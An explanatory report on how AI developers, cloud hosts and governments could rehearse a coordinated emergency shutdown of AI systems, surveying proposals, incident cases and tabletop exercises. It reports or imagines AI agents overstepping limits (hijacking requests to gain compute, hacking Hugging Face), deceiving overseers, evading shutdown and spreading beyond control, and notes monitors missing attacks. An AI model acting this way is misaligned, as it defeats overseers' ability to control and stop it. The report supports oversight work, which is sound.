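# Rehearsing a coordinated emergency shutdown of AI systems across several providers

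## What a coordinated shutdown involves and what an exercise can test

A coordinated shutdown of artificial intelligence (AI) systems is a halt that two or more independent organisations carry out in response to the same danger. A halt stops a system from running, being trained or using tools, and a pause is a halt that the organisation means to lift. Coordination is needed when a danger extends beyond one company. Several developers may have trained models with the same flaw, or one developer's model may run on another company's servers and act inside the software of thousands of customers. The gravest case is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. In this report, a "provider" is any organisation able to switch a system off, whether it is the developer, the cloud company that hosts the system or a business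 that operates it.

Several authors have proposed drills for a coordinated shutdown, but there is no public record of rival AI developers stopping live systems together in one. The evidence comes from related cases, including discussion exercises, companies' own rehearsals, real incidents, and older industries that practise coordinated stops. How useful each case is depends on which part of a system stopped, who controlled the shutdown, and how much of the response took place under real time pressure.

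### Layers of a system and who can stop them

Powerful AI systems run across many computers, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, so turning off one server does not turn off the system. Providers have to choose which layer to act on.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, lists the options for a model already in use. A developer can block particular users, cap the number of requests, remove features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. Shutting it down can mean withdrawing the model from the market, cutting power to the part of the data centre where it runs, destroying the model and its data, or barring its return until an independent review approves it.

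That list leaves out models still in training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, inference (running a finished model to produce outputs) and post-training (further training that adapts a finished model) as separate capacities. The distinction matters because stopping every training run would not shut down a dangerous model that is already running.

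| Layer | Who can stop it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | The developer, or the cloud host by shutting down the servers | Models that have finished training |
| Agents at work inside the developer | The developer | The public service |
| Public access | The developer, or a partner that serves its own copy | Internal use and training |
| One capability, such as web browsing | The developer, or an operator within its own product | The model, without that capability |
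| The underlying servers | The cloud host, or a developer that owns its data centre | Copies on other servers |

Developers have the finest control. O'Brien and colleagues note that only developers can restrict particular features of a model, while a cloud host may also be able to remove the model altogether, though contracts or technical arrangements can limit that power. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, restricts one capability by running agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) in closed environments and disabling internet access for some tasks. It also used to give those agents access to an internal service for installing software, so disabling internet access did not cut them off from every other system.

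An operator can shut down only what runs under its own account. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, that lets a customer halt a single request, a session, an agent or the whole company account, and block the credentials that the agent needs. The vendor claims that its product can stop even an agent that tries to evade the order.

Shutdown controls could in principle be built into the chips themselves. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should work only with a valid authorisation. Barnett and colleagues rate such hardware mechanisms as low in readiness, their grade for technology without working prototypes. They see no technological hurdle to data-centre controls, such as switches that turn off the chips. For the next few years, a drill would therefore have to rely on data-centre controls and the developers' own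 software.

Stopping more of a system also causes more disruption. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a full shutdown can break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They suggest keeping a list of safety-critical customers who retain access, or moving customers back to an earlier version of the model (a rollback). Neither option is safe in every emergency. The earlier version may have the same flaw, for example. Providers who plan to stop together have to agree on these exceptions beforehand. Otherwise one company will report that it has stopped after closing public access but leaving its internal agents running, while another will have powered down its servers.

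### Copies beyond any developer's switch

All these switches work only on copies that a provider controls. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. Closing the developer's website and cancelling every account would not affect a downloaded copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable. The switches also do not work on stolen copies, and would not work on any copy that a model managed to make of itself on outside machines.

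Most large deployments run on big clusters owned by cloud companies, so a host that identifies a dangerous copy of a model can turn it off, much as web hosts take down the servers of illegal marketplaces. Finding the copy is harder, and O'Brien and colleagues say that the methods for tracing an incident to a particular host still need work. Cloud hosts cannot turn off copies running on private hardware.

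In one of their invented scenarios, someone leaks the weights of one company's model, and users of the leaked model develop attacks that defeat the safety filters on a second company's more capable model. The second company withdraws its own model because that is the only one of the two it can stop. Industry and regulators then meet to discuss whether other models must be withdrawn too.

Open copies can help the defence too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Hugging Face used a Chinese model to fight the intrusion. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf argued that defenders need wide access to near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An exercise in which every model stops on command would therefore leave out the copies that attackers can still use and hide the risk that defenders lose their own tools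 in the shutdown.

### Six stages of a response

O'Brien and colleagues divide incident response into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery, adapting a scheme from cybersecurity. Timing a halt requires dividing the middle of that scheme into smaller steps. In detection, a monitoring tool or a person identifies a possible problem and raises an alarm. In verification, staff find out whether the alarm is real and whose system is behind it. Notification means telling everyone who must act, including the other providers. The decision to halt then comes from a person or an automatic rule with the necessary authority. Execution is stopping the systems, and confirmation is checking that they have stopped and reporting the result to the others.

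Another scenario from *Deployment corrections* goes through most of these stages in one night. A language model with internet access starts hijacking customers' requests to other copies of itself to gain computing power. From 1 a.m., about 15% of its responses are unrelated to the question. An automatic rule, triggered when customers mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory, closes the service to all but a few essential users. Those users still receive the strange responses, so the partial closure has not removed the cause. Security staff finish their analysis by 5 a.m. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, and the security team's leader consults the response plan and orders a full shutdown without asking anyone.

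Two features of the story apply to any exercise. First, the stages have no fixed order, since the automatic rule restricted access hours before anyone understood the problem. Second, verification took most of the night, but the decision took almost no time because the team leader held standing authority, which is permission given in advance to a named person or automatic rule to order a halt without further approval.

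Real responses have stalled at the same points. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face peaked, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. Identifying the source of the attack was a separate task. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates a later alert to 19 July and the evidence implicating OpenAI's own agents to the following day.

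OpenAI has since set itself a 30-minute limit, but press accounts differ on what it covers. Axios reports that responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, which means the limit covers verification and decision, and a person orders the pause. CyberScoop reports that staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes and that unresolved problems will pause the work automatically, which means the limit covers notification. Two companies could both promise "30 minutes" and mean different stages, so participants in a joint exercise need to agree on when each time limit starts and ends.

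### What each kind of exercise can time

Emergency planners classify exercises by how much of the response is real. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the exercise doctrine of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), defines a tabletop exercise as a discussion in response to a scenario. A facilitator presents problems and participants talk through what they would do. The discussion takes place in what the doctrine calls a "no-fault environment". In more advanced versions, the organisers change the situation during the discussion by adding new information, called injects.

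In a functional exercise, staff use their real plans and procedures in real time, but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. Controllers introduce events (injects) from a prepared list, and evaluators compare the staff's actions with the plans. The format suits exercises with several organisations, and the Department of Energy's *Functional Exercise (FE)* definition explicitly allows more than one agency.

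In a live drill, providers actually stop or restrict real systems or traffic. FEMA uses "drill" more narrowly, for a check of one function, usually inside one organisation, with results measured against set standards. The closest official term for stopping or restricting systems is "test". *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), published by the US standards institute NIST, reserves that word for measured trials of systems in conditions as close to normal operation as possible. Its examples include removing power from a system and checking whether a chain of emergency phone calls finishes within a time limit. The guide covers only single organisations. The closest model for coordination between organisations is FEMA's full-scale exercise, in which several agencies mobilise real people and resources.

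A tabletop exercise cannot time any of the six stages. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1110-2-13*, a 1996 pamphlet, describes the format as low-stress, with "little attention to real-time" and only rough attempts to simulate actual conditions. Participants can stop at any point to discuss. If a group takes ten minutes to agree that it would halt a model, that does not show how long a board would take to decide at night. A tabletop can still reveal a missing phone number, or a decision that everyone present thought was someone else's to make.

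Functional exercises can time notification and decision well because they use real people, phones and approval rules. They can also time verification if the organisers give staff raw logs to interpret. A message announcing that a model has gone rogue would leave staff nothing to verify. Exercises can time only part of execution. An engineer may find the right command and get permission to use it, but the exercise doesn't show how long thousands of servers would take to stop, or whether some would keep running. Any confirmation that follows shows only that the reporting channel works.

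Execution and technical confirmation can be timed only in a live drill. This is also the most disruptive form of exercise, for the same reasons that a real shutdown is disruptive. Providers could limit the damage by stopping only a training run or a small share of traffic, but the result would then apply only to that layer and that share. An announced drill is also a weak test of the decision to halt, because that decision has largely been made beforehand.

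Detection needs a separate test, because most scenarios start with the alarm and so can't reveal a failure to raise one. Organisers can plant a signal and see whether the monitoring finds it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried its automated monitoring on 40 attacks simulated for the test. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

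### How the slowest provider sets the joint halt time

The central measure for a coordinated shutdown is the joint halt time: the time from the first alarm until the last participating provider has confirmed that its systems have stopped. Any delay in detection comes on top, because the clock starts only with the alarm. If one verification serves all the providers and they then act in parallel, the calculation is

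joint halt time = verification + the longest of (notification + decision + execution + confirmation).

An invented example with three providers shows how this behaves. Verification takes 30 minutes, after which each provider needs the following times, in minutes.

| Provider | Notification | Decision | Execution | Confirmation | Own total | Total from alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | – | – | 15 | 45 |
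| B | 20 | 60 | 15 | 10 | 105 | 135 |
| C | 45 | 180 | 30 | 15 | 270 | 300 |

The joint halt time is 300 minutes. The average of the three totals is 160 minutes, but that matches no provider's time and hides the danger that C's systems keep running for four hours after A has confirmed its halt. During those hours, A bears the losses from stopping while C keeps its customers, which is one reason firms may hesitate to go first.

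If C's engineers halve their execution time, the joint halt time falls by 15 minutes, to 285. If C instead gives a duty officer standing authority and its decision takes 10 minutes, C finishes after 130 minutes and B becomes the slowest provider. The joint halt time is then 135 minutes, less than half the original, even though execution takes as long as before. Speeding up C further would not reduce the joint halt time. If B then gave a duty officer the same authority and also took 10 minutes to decide, its total would fall to 85 minutes, but the joint halt time would fall only to 130 because C would again be the slowest.

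The result also depends on trust. If C doesn't trust the first verification and spends another 30 minutes doing its own, the total rises from 300 minutes to 330. An exercise that gives all players the same undisputed facts won't measure this delay.

A deadline is harder for several providers to meet together than for one to meet alone. If each of five providers meets a deadline with probability 0.9, and their successes are independent, all five meet it with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. For the group to reach 0.9, each provider would need a probability of about 0.98. Independence is a strong assumption, because a failed messaging service or a public holiday could delay several providers at once. Without it, the chance that all five succeed is between 0.5, if their failures never coincide, and 0.9, if they always do. A single joint drill is weak evidence of where a group falls in that range,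 because a group with a 0.59 chance of success would more likely than not pass its first drill but would still miss the deadline about two times in five.

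## Proposals for shutdown drills and joint pauses

Anyone writing a shutdown drill must decide beforehand who gives the order, what event justifies it, which systems have to stop, when each time limit starts, and how everyone resumes normal operation. Researchers and campaigners have published several plans for halting dangerous AI in an emergency, and in 2026 three leading developers said they would support a joint pause under certain conditions. Most of the plans call for regular exercises, but few contain enough detail to run one.

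### A kill switch held by regulators

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of policy recommendations for the UK AI Safety Summit of 2023, contains the most explicit design. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to build a "kill switch" for AI. Government staff would monitor the development of the most advanced systems and raise an alarm if the risk exceeded an acceptable level. Regulators would then tell the developer, or the company that supplies its computing power, to stop a training run or withdraw a deployed model.

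Under one proposal, a single country would first register every AI project above a set amount of training computation, keep a direct line to executives and researchers at the companies running them, and employ a small team to activate the emergency response. An international consortium would later take on the same role across borders. Because the government would order each company to stop, developers would not need to agree with one another, and no firm would have to volunteer to stop first. However, the plan depends on one office, and if its staff miss the danger or can't reach a provider at night, the halt will be late everywhere.

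Miotti proposes a drill every few months. In his example, the government imagines that a new way of wording requests lets ChatGPT users carry out highly dangerous cyberattacks. It contacts OpenAI, and together they actually withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. Regulators would measure how long it takes to halt a training run or withdraw a model, and check that they can quickly reach developers and compute providers.

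An organiser could almost write a single-company drill from this description, which gives the scenario, the caller, the recipient and the main measurement. The organiser would still have to decide whether "withdraw" covers partners' copies and internal use. A planned outage of a few minutes would also limit what the drill could reveal, because slow servers might still be running when the order to restore the service arrived. OpenAI's staff would also need a way to check that the caller represents the government, because otherwise anyone who could imitate a regulator could shut down ChatGPT.

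Calling several providers one after another delays the shutdown, and a drill with OpenAI alone would not reveal this delay. Suppose an official phones five providers in turn, each call takes six minutes, and each provider then needs 40 minutes to decide, stop its systems and confirm. The fifth provider gets its instructions after 30 minutes and finishes after 70. If the official reached all five in one six-minute group call, they would all finish after 46 minutes.

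The design also gives no value for the threshold that sets off the alarm. Miotti does propose capping the computation used to train any one system at 10²⁴ operations, which he puts at around the size of ChatGPT. Regulators could use that cap to decide which projects to prohibit, but not to determine when a model already in use had become an emergency.

### The first 48 hours of a government response

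*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. One of its scenarios could become a tabletop exercise with little editing. In it, a developer has a system that speeds up its AI research tenfold. Tests suggest that the system will soon be able to deceive the scientists overseeing it, and that it can find flaws in the software containing it. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because they fear that a less cautious competitor will overtake them. An organiser could reveal these events one at a time and ask officials when they would step in.

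Under one proposed plan, the government responds to the first warning signs within 48 hours by halting further development of the system, securing the model's parameters against theft and calling a meeting of AI and national security experts. A single deadline for all three tasks is too loose for a drill, because a team could hold the meeting on the first morning, halt development in the 47th hour and still pass.

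The plan also stops only one developer in those 48 hours, so the competitor that worried the company's leaders could carry on. Wasil and colleagues address that problem only in the following weeks and years, when they imagine the government nationalising advanced AI development and seeking an agreement with China. Organisers could use the plan to rehearse a government stopping one company, but they would have to invent the part in which rivals stop too.

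The paper recommends written plans with triggers, flowcharts, and contact details for AI companies, compute providers and security officials. It also recommends a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, and regular drills to test both the technical systems and the organisational procedures. It warns that a junior official might receive a worrying report and not know whom to tell, or that a senior official might dismiss the warning because they don't understand why a system that automates AI research is a security threat. A functional exercise could test for both failures by sending a plausible report to a junior official, without explaining its importance, and timing how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to act. Miotti's design depends on this internal reporting working before the government makes its first call to a company.

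Wasil and colleagues also suggest that developers might have to report how they would shut down or delete a model in a national security emergency, citing a 2024 California Senate bill. Regulators would need a test as well as this report to know that the procedure works.

### What counts as an emergency

The lack of a trigger extends well beyond these two plans. A study published by the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation protocols and train with them regularly. Participants in the discussions behind RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* also wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance.

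Without a threshold for declaring an emergency, organisers who declare one themselves make the most difficult decision for the players. If they leave the question open, one company may declare an emergency hours before another. That disagreement would be a useful finding in a tabletop exercise, but in a timed one it would be hard to distinguish from slowness in carrying out the halt.

A failed safety test could serve as a more precise trigger. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers already use such tests. A company tests its models for a specific dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. If a model reaches a set threshold, the company applies its promised safeguards, which may include pausing deployment. At the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twenty companies went further and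 pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

These policies commit each company to act on its own models. In a coordinated pause, a company whose model failed a test would also have to tell its rivals, the rivals would have to check whether their own models had the same capability, and they would all have to stop the same kind of work until they had adequate safeguards. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to share information about risks, according to Zhang and colleagues. Sharing a warning doesn't oblige the recipients to stop, and an agreement among rivals to hold back their products might breach competition law.

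An organiser could build a functional exercise around an invented test result, sending it to one company and observing what the others do when they hear about it. The most valuable measurement could be how long the others spend repeating the test before they believe a competitor.

Some of these duties have moved from voluntary policy into law. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Zhang and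 colleagues describe all of these as deadlines for telling the authorities. Even under the 24-hour limit, rivals could run models with the same flaw for most of a day before the developer reported the incident.

### Automatic breakers and escalating orders

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that no single procedure suits every loss of control. Some incidents are accidental. For example, many AI agents might interact faster than people can follow and use up energy or money before anyone intervenes. For these incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts on stock exchanges. Disconnecting the systems from each other should be enough to end the runaway process.

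Other incidents are adversarial, meaning that an AI system deliberately works against human control. In these cases, people would authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each in force until they had verified it was safe to lift. Gruetzemacher groups both kinds of response by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Response to an adversarial system | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|
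| 0: at most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, closed environments, points at which a person must approve |
| 1: wider limits on infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency controls on computing power |
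| 2: shutdown of critical infrastructure | Turning off power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure across borders |

Most coordinated shutdowns would fall into class 1. Gruetzemacher doubts that an incident would ever require closing only two or three data centres, because a system that had spread beyond one would probably have spread much further. A drill among three large cloud companies could still be realistic, since they own many data centres between them, but stopping only one at each company would be a poor rehearsal for a shutdown across many sites.

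Circuit breakers are the easier half of the framework to test, because an engineer could feed a false reading into the monitoring system and time the disconnection without asking anyone for a decision. A breaker also needs a trip point, but the framework gives only the principle that the incident should be about as damaging as the shutdown. If closing a cloud region would cost $200 million, the operator should close it when the incident threatens losses of about that size.

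This rule doesn't account for false alarms. Suppose staff believe that an alarm has a 10% chance of being real and that a shutdown would prevent all the damage. If they compare expected losses, the shutdown is worthwhile only when 10% of the threatened damage exceeds $200 million, so the threatened damage must be above $2 billion. If further checks raise the probability to 50%, that threshold falls to $400 million. The threshold therefore depends heavily on verification, which Gruetzemacher leaves outside his framework along with detection. He acknowledges that staff would need to tell whether an incident was accidental or adversarial, and that his framework needs significant further work before anyone could implement it. An organiser could choose responses from his table but would have to write the rules for alarms, evidence and approval.

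His account of what happens after a halt is more useful. If operators restart their systems before removing the cause, they return to the situation that made the halt necessary. He suggests bringing systems back in a "safe mode" for checks before normal work resumes. The brief ChatGPT outage in *Taking control* would test the off switch, but because the service would return on a timetable, nobody would get practice deciding whether it was safe to turn back on.

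In an appendix on emergency shutdowns, Barnett and colleagues suggest using a rogue system's internet address to trace the hardware it is running on. They warn that the search could be effectively impossible if copies had spread to personal computers or a hijacked network. Their last resorts, which they present only as subjects for research, include cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area.

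Nobody could safely rehearse those measures on real infrastructure, but providers could rehearse the search. Organisers might hide a harmless program on rented servers and time how long the cloud companies take to find it. The test would also show whether the authorities have an up-to-date list of data centres to contact. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips or inspecting data centres, so any gaps in the list would have non-technical causes.

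### China's four phases

China has more of the administrative structure in place. Its Emergency Response Law divides crisis management into four phases. The first covers preventing emergencies and preparing for them, the second watching for danger and issuing warnings, the third the response itself, including rescue work, and the fourth recovery and rebuilding. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services and define four levels of severity.

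A drill could use those levels as a graded trigger, which most other proposals lack. But Zhang and colleagues point out that China's existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and it is unclear how well those rules would fit a loss of control. For more serious cases, they propose that developers have dedicated channels to the authorities and suspend both public and internal access to a critically dangerous model. Under their proposal, compute providers could also cut off the hardware that a rogue system needs to spread.

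The proposal places exercises in the recovery phase, where developers, compute providers and government agencies would hold regular tabletop simulations of past incidents and near misses. These would help staff remember what they had learned, but they wouldn't measure how long a halt takes, and they would give staff little practice for a joint shutdown with no precedent. The proposal covers this point only briefly, partly because its stated focus is closer to fire-resistant buildings than to fire escapes.

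A case from early 2026 better shows how an order might spread. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had become popular at Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. An industry alliance also told organisations to monitor the agent for abnormal behaviour and shut down any risks they discovered. The restrictions depended on the many organisations that ran the software, as would any halt of openly available AI. The account by Zhang and colleagues shows that Chinese regulators could issue such instructions, but not how quickly each organisation complied.

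### Pledges to pause if others do

The companies' own proposals depend on agreement among rivals. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and the chief executive of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause, but no company committed to going first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July report that grades developers on safety, lists the conditions attached to these statements. Several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on identical terms, with some way to verify that everyone was complying.

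According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approach danger thresholds. Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026, for example, dropped a commitment to pause development if safety measures were inadequate. The company cited collective action problems, meaning the disadvantage of stopping alone. Miotti had already objected that early versions of such policies let a company break its own rules if it thought a competitor was creating unacceptable risks.

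Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that its review panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns. This is a reason to be cautious about the grades. It matters less when judging whether a company's published commitments have changed, because anyone can check that by comparing the old and new versions.

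A reasonable argument for the conditions is that if only the more careful developers pause, the less careful ones may take the lead, and the world could end up with more dangerous systems. This argument is strongest for a long pause in development, when the danger comes from the whole industry's progress. It is much weaker when one company's agents are already causing damage, because stopping them would end that damage whatever the company's rivals did. A company that applied its conditions for a long pause in such an emergency would leave its system running while it negotiated.

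The Future of Life Institute objects that the pledges do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. An organiser would need these terms to write a timed drill. The organiser would also have to define "at the same time", for example as all companies stopping within 15 minutes of one another. Otherwise a firm could complain that a rival had gained an advantage by stopping slightly later.

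If every company waits for proof that the others have stopped, none will stop. A neutral body might avoid this by collecting each company's agreement privately and announcing a common stopping time once all had agreed. But if the pause requires unanimity, one refusal among five companies would still prevent the other four from pausing. A tabletop exercise could test this by telling one participant to refuse and asking the rest whether they would pause without it. Their answers wouldn't predict what they would do with real revenue at stake, but would show whether they considered unanimity a firm requirement.

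The organisers would also need to know who can speak for each company. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt deployment independently of its executives. It also urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The pledges require China's participation, but the institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published safety frameworks. Before joining a timed exercise, each of the three would have to tell the organisers who may order a halt and which systems that person can stop.

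## Tabletop exercises held on AI emergencies

On 13 June 2024, the US government held its first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gathered more than 50 AI experts for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Since then, RAND and other organisations have taken officials through dozens of imagined AI crises. In several, the players tried to work out how to shut systems down.

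### Companies in the room

CISA ran the Reston exercise through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between government and industry to plan for and respond to cyberattacks. CISA named 13 participating companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the chipmaker NVIDIA. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* puts the total at 15. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense also took part, and cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

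A shutdown exercise would need many of the same participants, because they included a leading AI developer (OpenAI) and two of the largest cloud hosts. But Google and Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rivals, are not among the 13 companies that CISA named.

In the three-module scenario, hackers got past an AI agent that an organisation had customised to defend its email system, according to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024). The organisation could turn off the failed agent without involving anyone else. A coordinated shutdown would become necessary only if the weakness lay in an underlying model that other organisations also used. Organisers could have added that complication with a single inject, such as a message from a second company reporting the same failure.

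The exercise was partly meant to settle what counts as an AI incident. Clayton Romans, an associate director at the collaborative, told CyberScoop that an incident could endanger an AI system or another system that an AI had created. He wanted companies new to the partnership to share a vocabulary with those that had worked with CISA for years. His description fits an attack on AI better than a model that has escaped its operator's control, so a company could have learned the vocabulary and still not known how to report a loss of control.

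CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives for the Reston exercise and the one that followed it. Three are to find opportunities for information sharing, improve it, and assess what government, industry and foreign partners need from it. The other is to examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages. None of the objectives mentions halting a system, alone or with other companies, though participants may have discussed turning something off when they described their response procedures.

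The organisers kept some government participants out of part of the exercise. This can make notification more realistic, even in a discussion, because those outside the room know only what the others decide to tell them. An exercise on coordinated shutdown could separate rival companies in the same way.

The format left little time for anything more demanding. The three modules and the opening and closing remarks had to fit into four hours, so each module averaged at most 80 minutes. If more than 50 people had shared that time equally, each would have spoken for about a minute and a half per module. CISA's public accounts do not include response times or describe participants' decisions. The agency did not release details of the modules at the time, though it later posted scenario documents from the series.

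CISA used both exercises to develop a playbook meant to help government, industry and foreign partners coordinate their response to AI security incidents. In the second, AI companies tested a draft with critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their own systems. Those operators matter for a shutdown because they would lose a service when a developer withdrew its model, and they could explain which uses could not safely stop. CISA had promised the playbook by the end of 2024 and published it in January 2025. CISA does not say in its account of the series what the second exercise changed in the draft.

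### Officials in search of an off switch

In RAND's exercises, players act as a government that wants to stop an AI system it does not own. By October 2025, RAND researchers had run 52 sessions on nine crisis scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that often means AI able to match people at every intellectual task. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so there were about 13 players per session on average.

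The format, called "Day After", needs no preparation from the players. They act as members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on the crisis, they discuss what to recommend, and then a second briefing changes the situation. Some scenarios have little to do with shutdowns. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures such as better biological surveillance and early warning.

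The scenario closest to a coordinated shutdown is "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the scenario, in which a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world. In the first turn, the players must decide how to respond, how to prevent another attack, and whether to shut down digital systems, all without knowing who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that the attack was carried out by uncontrolled AI agents, whose goals are unknown and which have spread through systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

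Fifty people took part in the four sessions. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven who had held senior posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Everyone in the last session had worked in government, while 11 of the 12 players in the third were analysts. No group included representatives of AI companies or cloud hosts, although the players repeatedly raised the need for private companies to act.

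#### The question of who did it

The players spent much of the first turn trying to work out who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks before the agent spread. They saw no way to do both, because mobilising against China would destroy the cooperation they might need an hour later.

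This verification problem is more serious than the one a single company faces, because a government that wrongly blames another country may lose the partner it needs for a joint halt, while a developer that misreads an alarm may interrupt its own customers needlessly. In all four sessions, several players called for investment in faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks and wanted to know whether an attack by an AI agent was deliberate or accidental.

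Attribution dominated the exercise partly because RAND's researchers had left the attacker's identity out of the first briefing. The exercise shows how uncertainty about the attacker divided the players' options, but not how long real investigators would take to identify the attacker. RAND plans further sessions in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly. If those groups still can't agree on a shutdown, better attribution alone won't be enough.

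The players called some responses "no-regret", meaning that they made sense whoever was responsible. These included isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Such measures are good candidates for standing authority, since a duty officer could order them before anyone had identified the attacker. But "no-regret" is too generous a term for isolating a data centre, because everyone whose services ran there would lose them even if the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

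#### Options that stalled

In all four sessions, players wanted to shut down systems that the agents might have infected, but they had difficulty saying which systems, who would do it and how. Smith and colleagues record several options and the obstacles players raised.

| Option | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Shut down robots, vehicles and control systems across the country | Players doubted that the United States could do it and did not know the wider social and economic effects |
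| Shut down only the riskiest of these systems | Nobody knew which were most vulnerable, and the government had poor means of coordinating with the companies that made and ran them |
| Disconnect critical infrastructure before the agents reached it | Players had no list of what to unplug first and fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors |
| Use shutdown switches inside the products | A compromised system might not obey a software switch, so some players wanted physical ones; others worried about security and civil rights |
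| Attack the agents, by measures ranging from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic weapons | Players did not know how best to carry out an attack |

Most of these options target the machines that the agents could take over, while the AI model itself might still be running elsewhere. This is reasonable once copies have spread beyond any provider's control, but it makes the shutdown far harder to organise. The government would have to reach many manufacturers and operators of vulnerable robots and vehicles, some of them abroad, rather than the handful of companies it might need to reach to stop one model on a few large clouds. The players also had no list of the systems in use.

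An impostor could misuse a remote switch, just as one could fake a call from a regulator to a developer. A physical switch on each machine avoids that danger but takes much longer to use, because someone has to visit every machine.

Players in one session pointed out that agents this capable had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials could not rely on their usual ways of reaching companies and allies. The players themselves could still talk across a table, so organisers of a more realistic exercise could separate them and take away email or telephones partway through.

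The public might also start its own shutdown. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying machines that could be dangerous, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The two groups that discussed this disagreed, but both thought the government would need clear public messages whatever it decided.

In every session, at least some players argued that the United States would need AI-enabled defences against AI-enabled attacks. They wanted a plan to keep developing and deploying AI for cyber defence during the emergency. Such a plan would conflict with a halt that covers every developer. If officials exempted defensive work, each company would have an incentive to describe its work as defensive.

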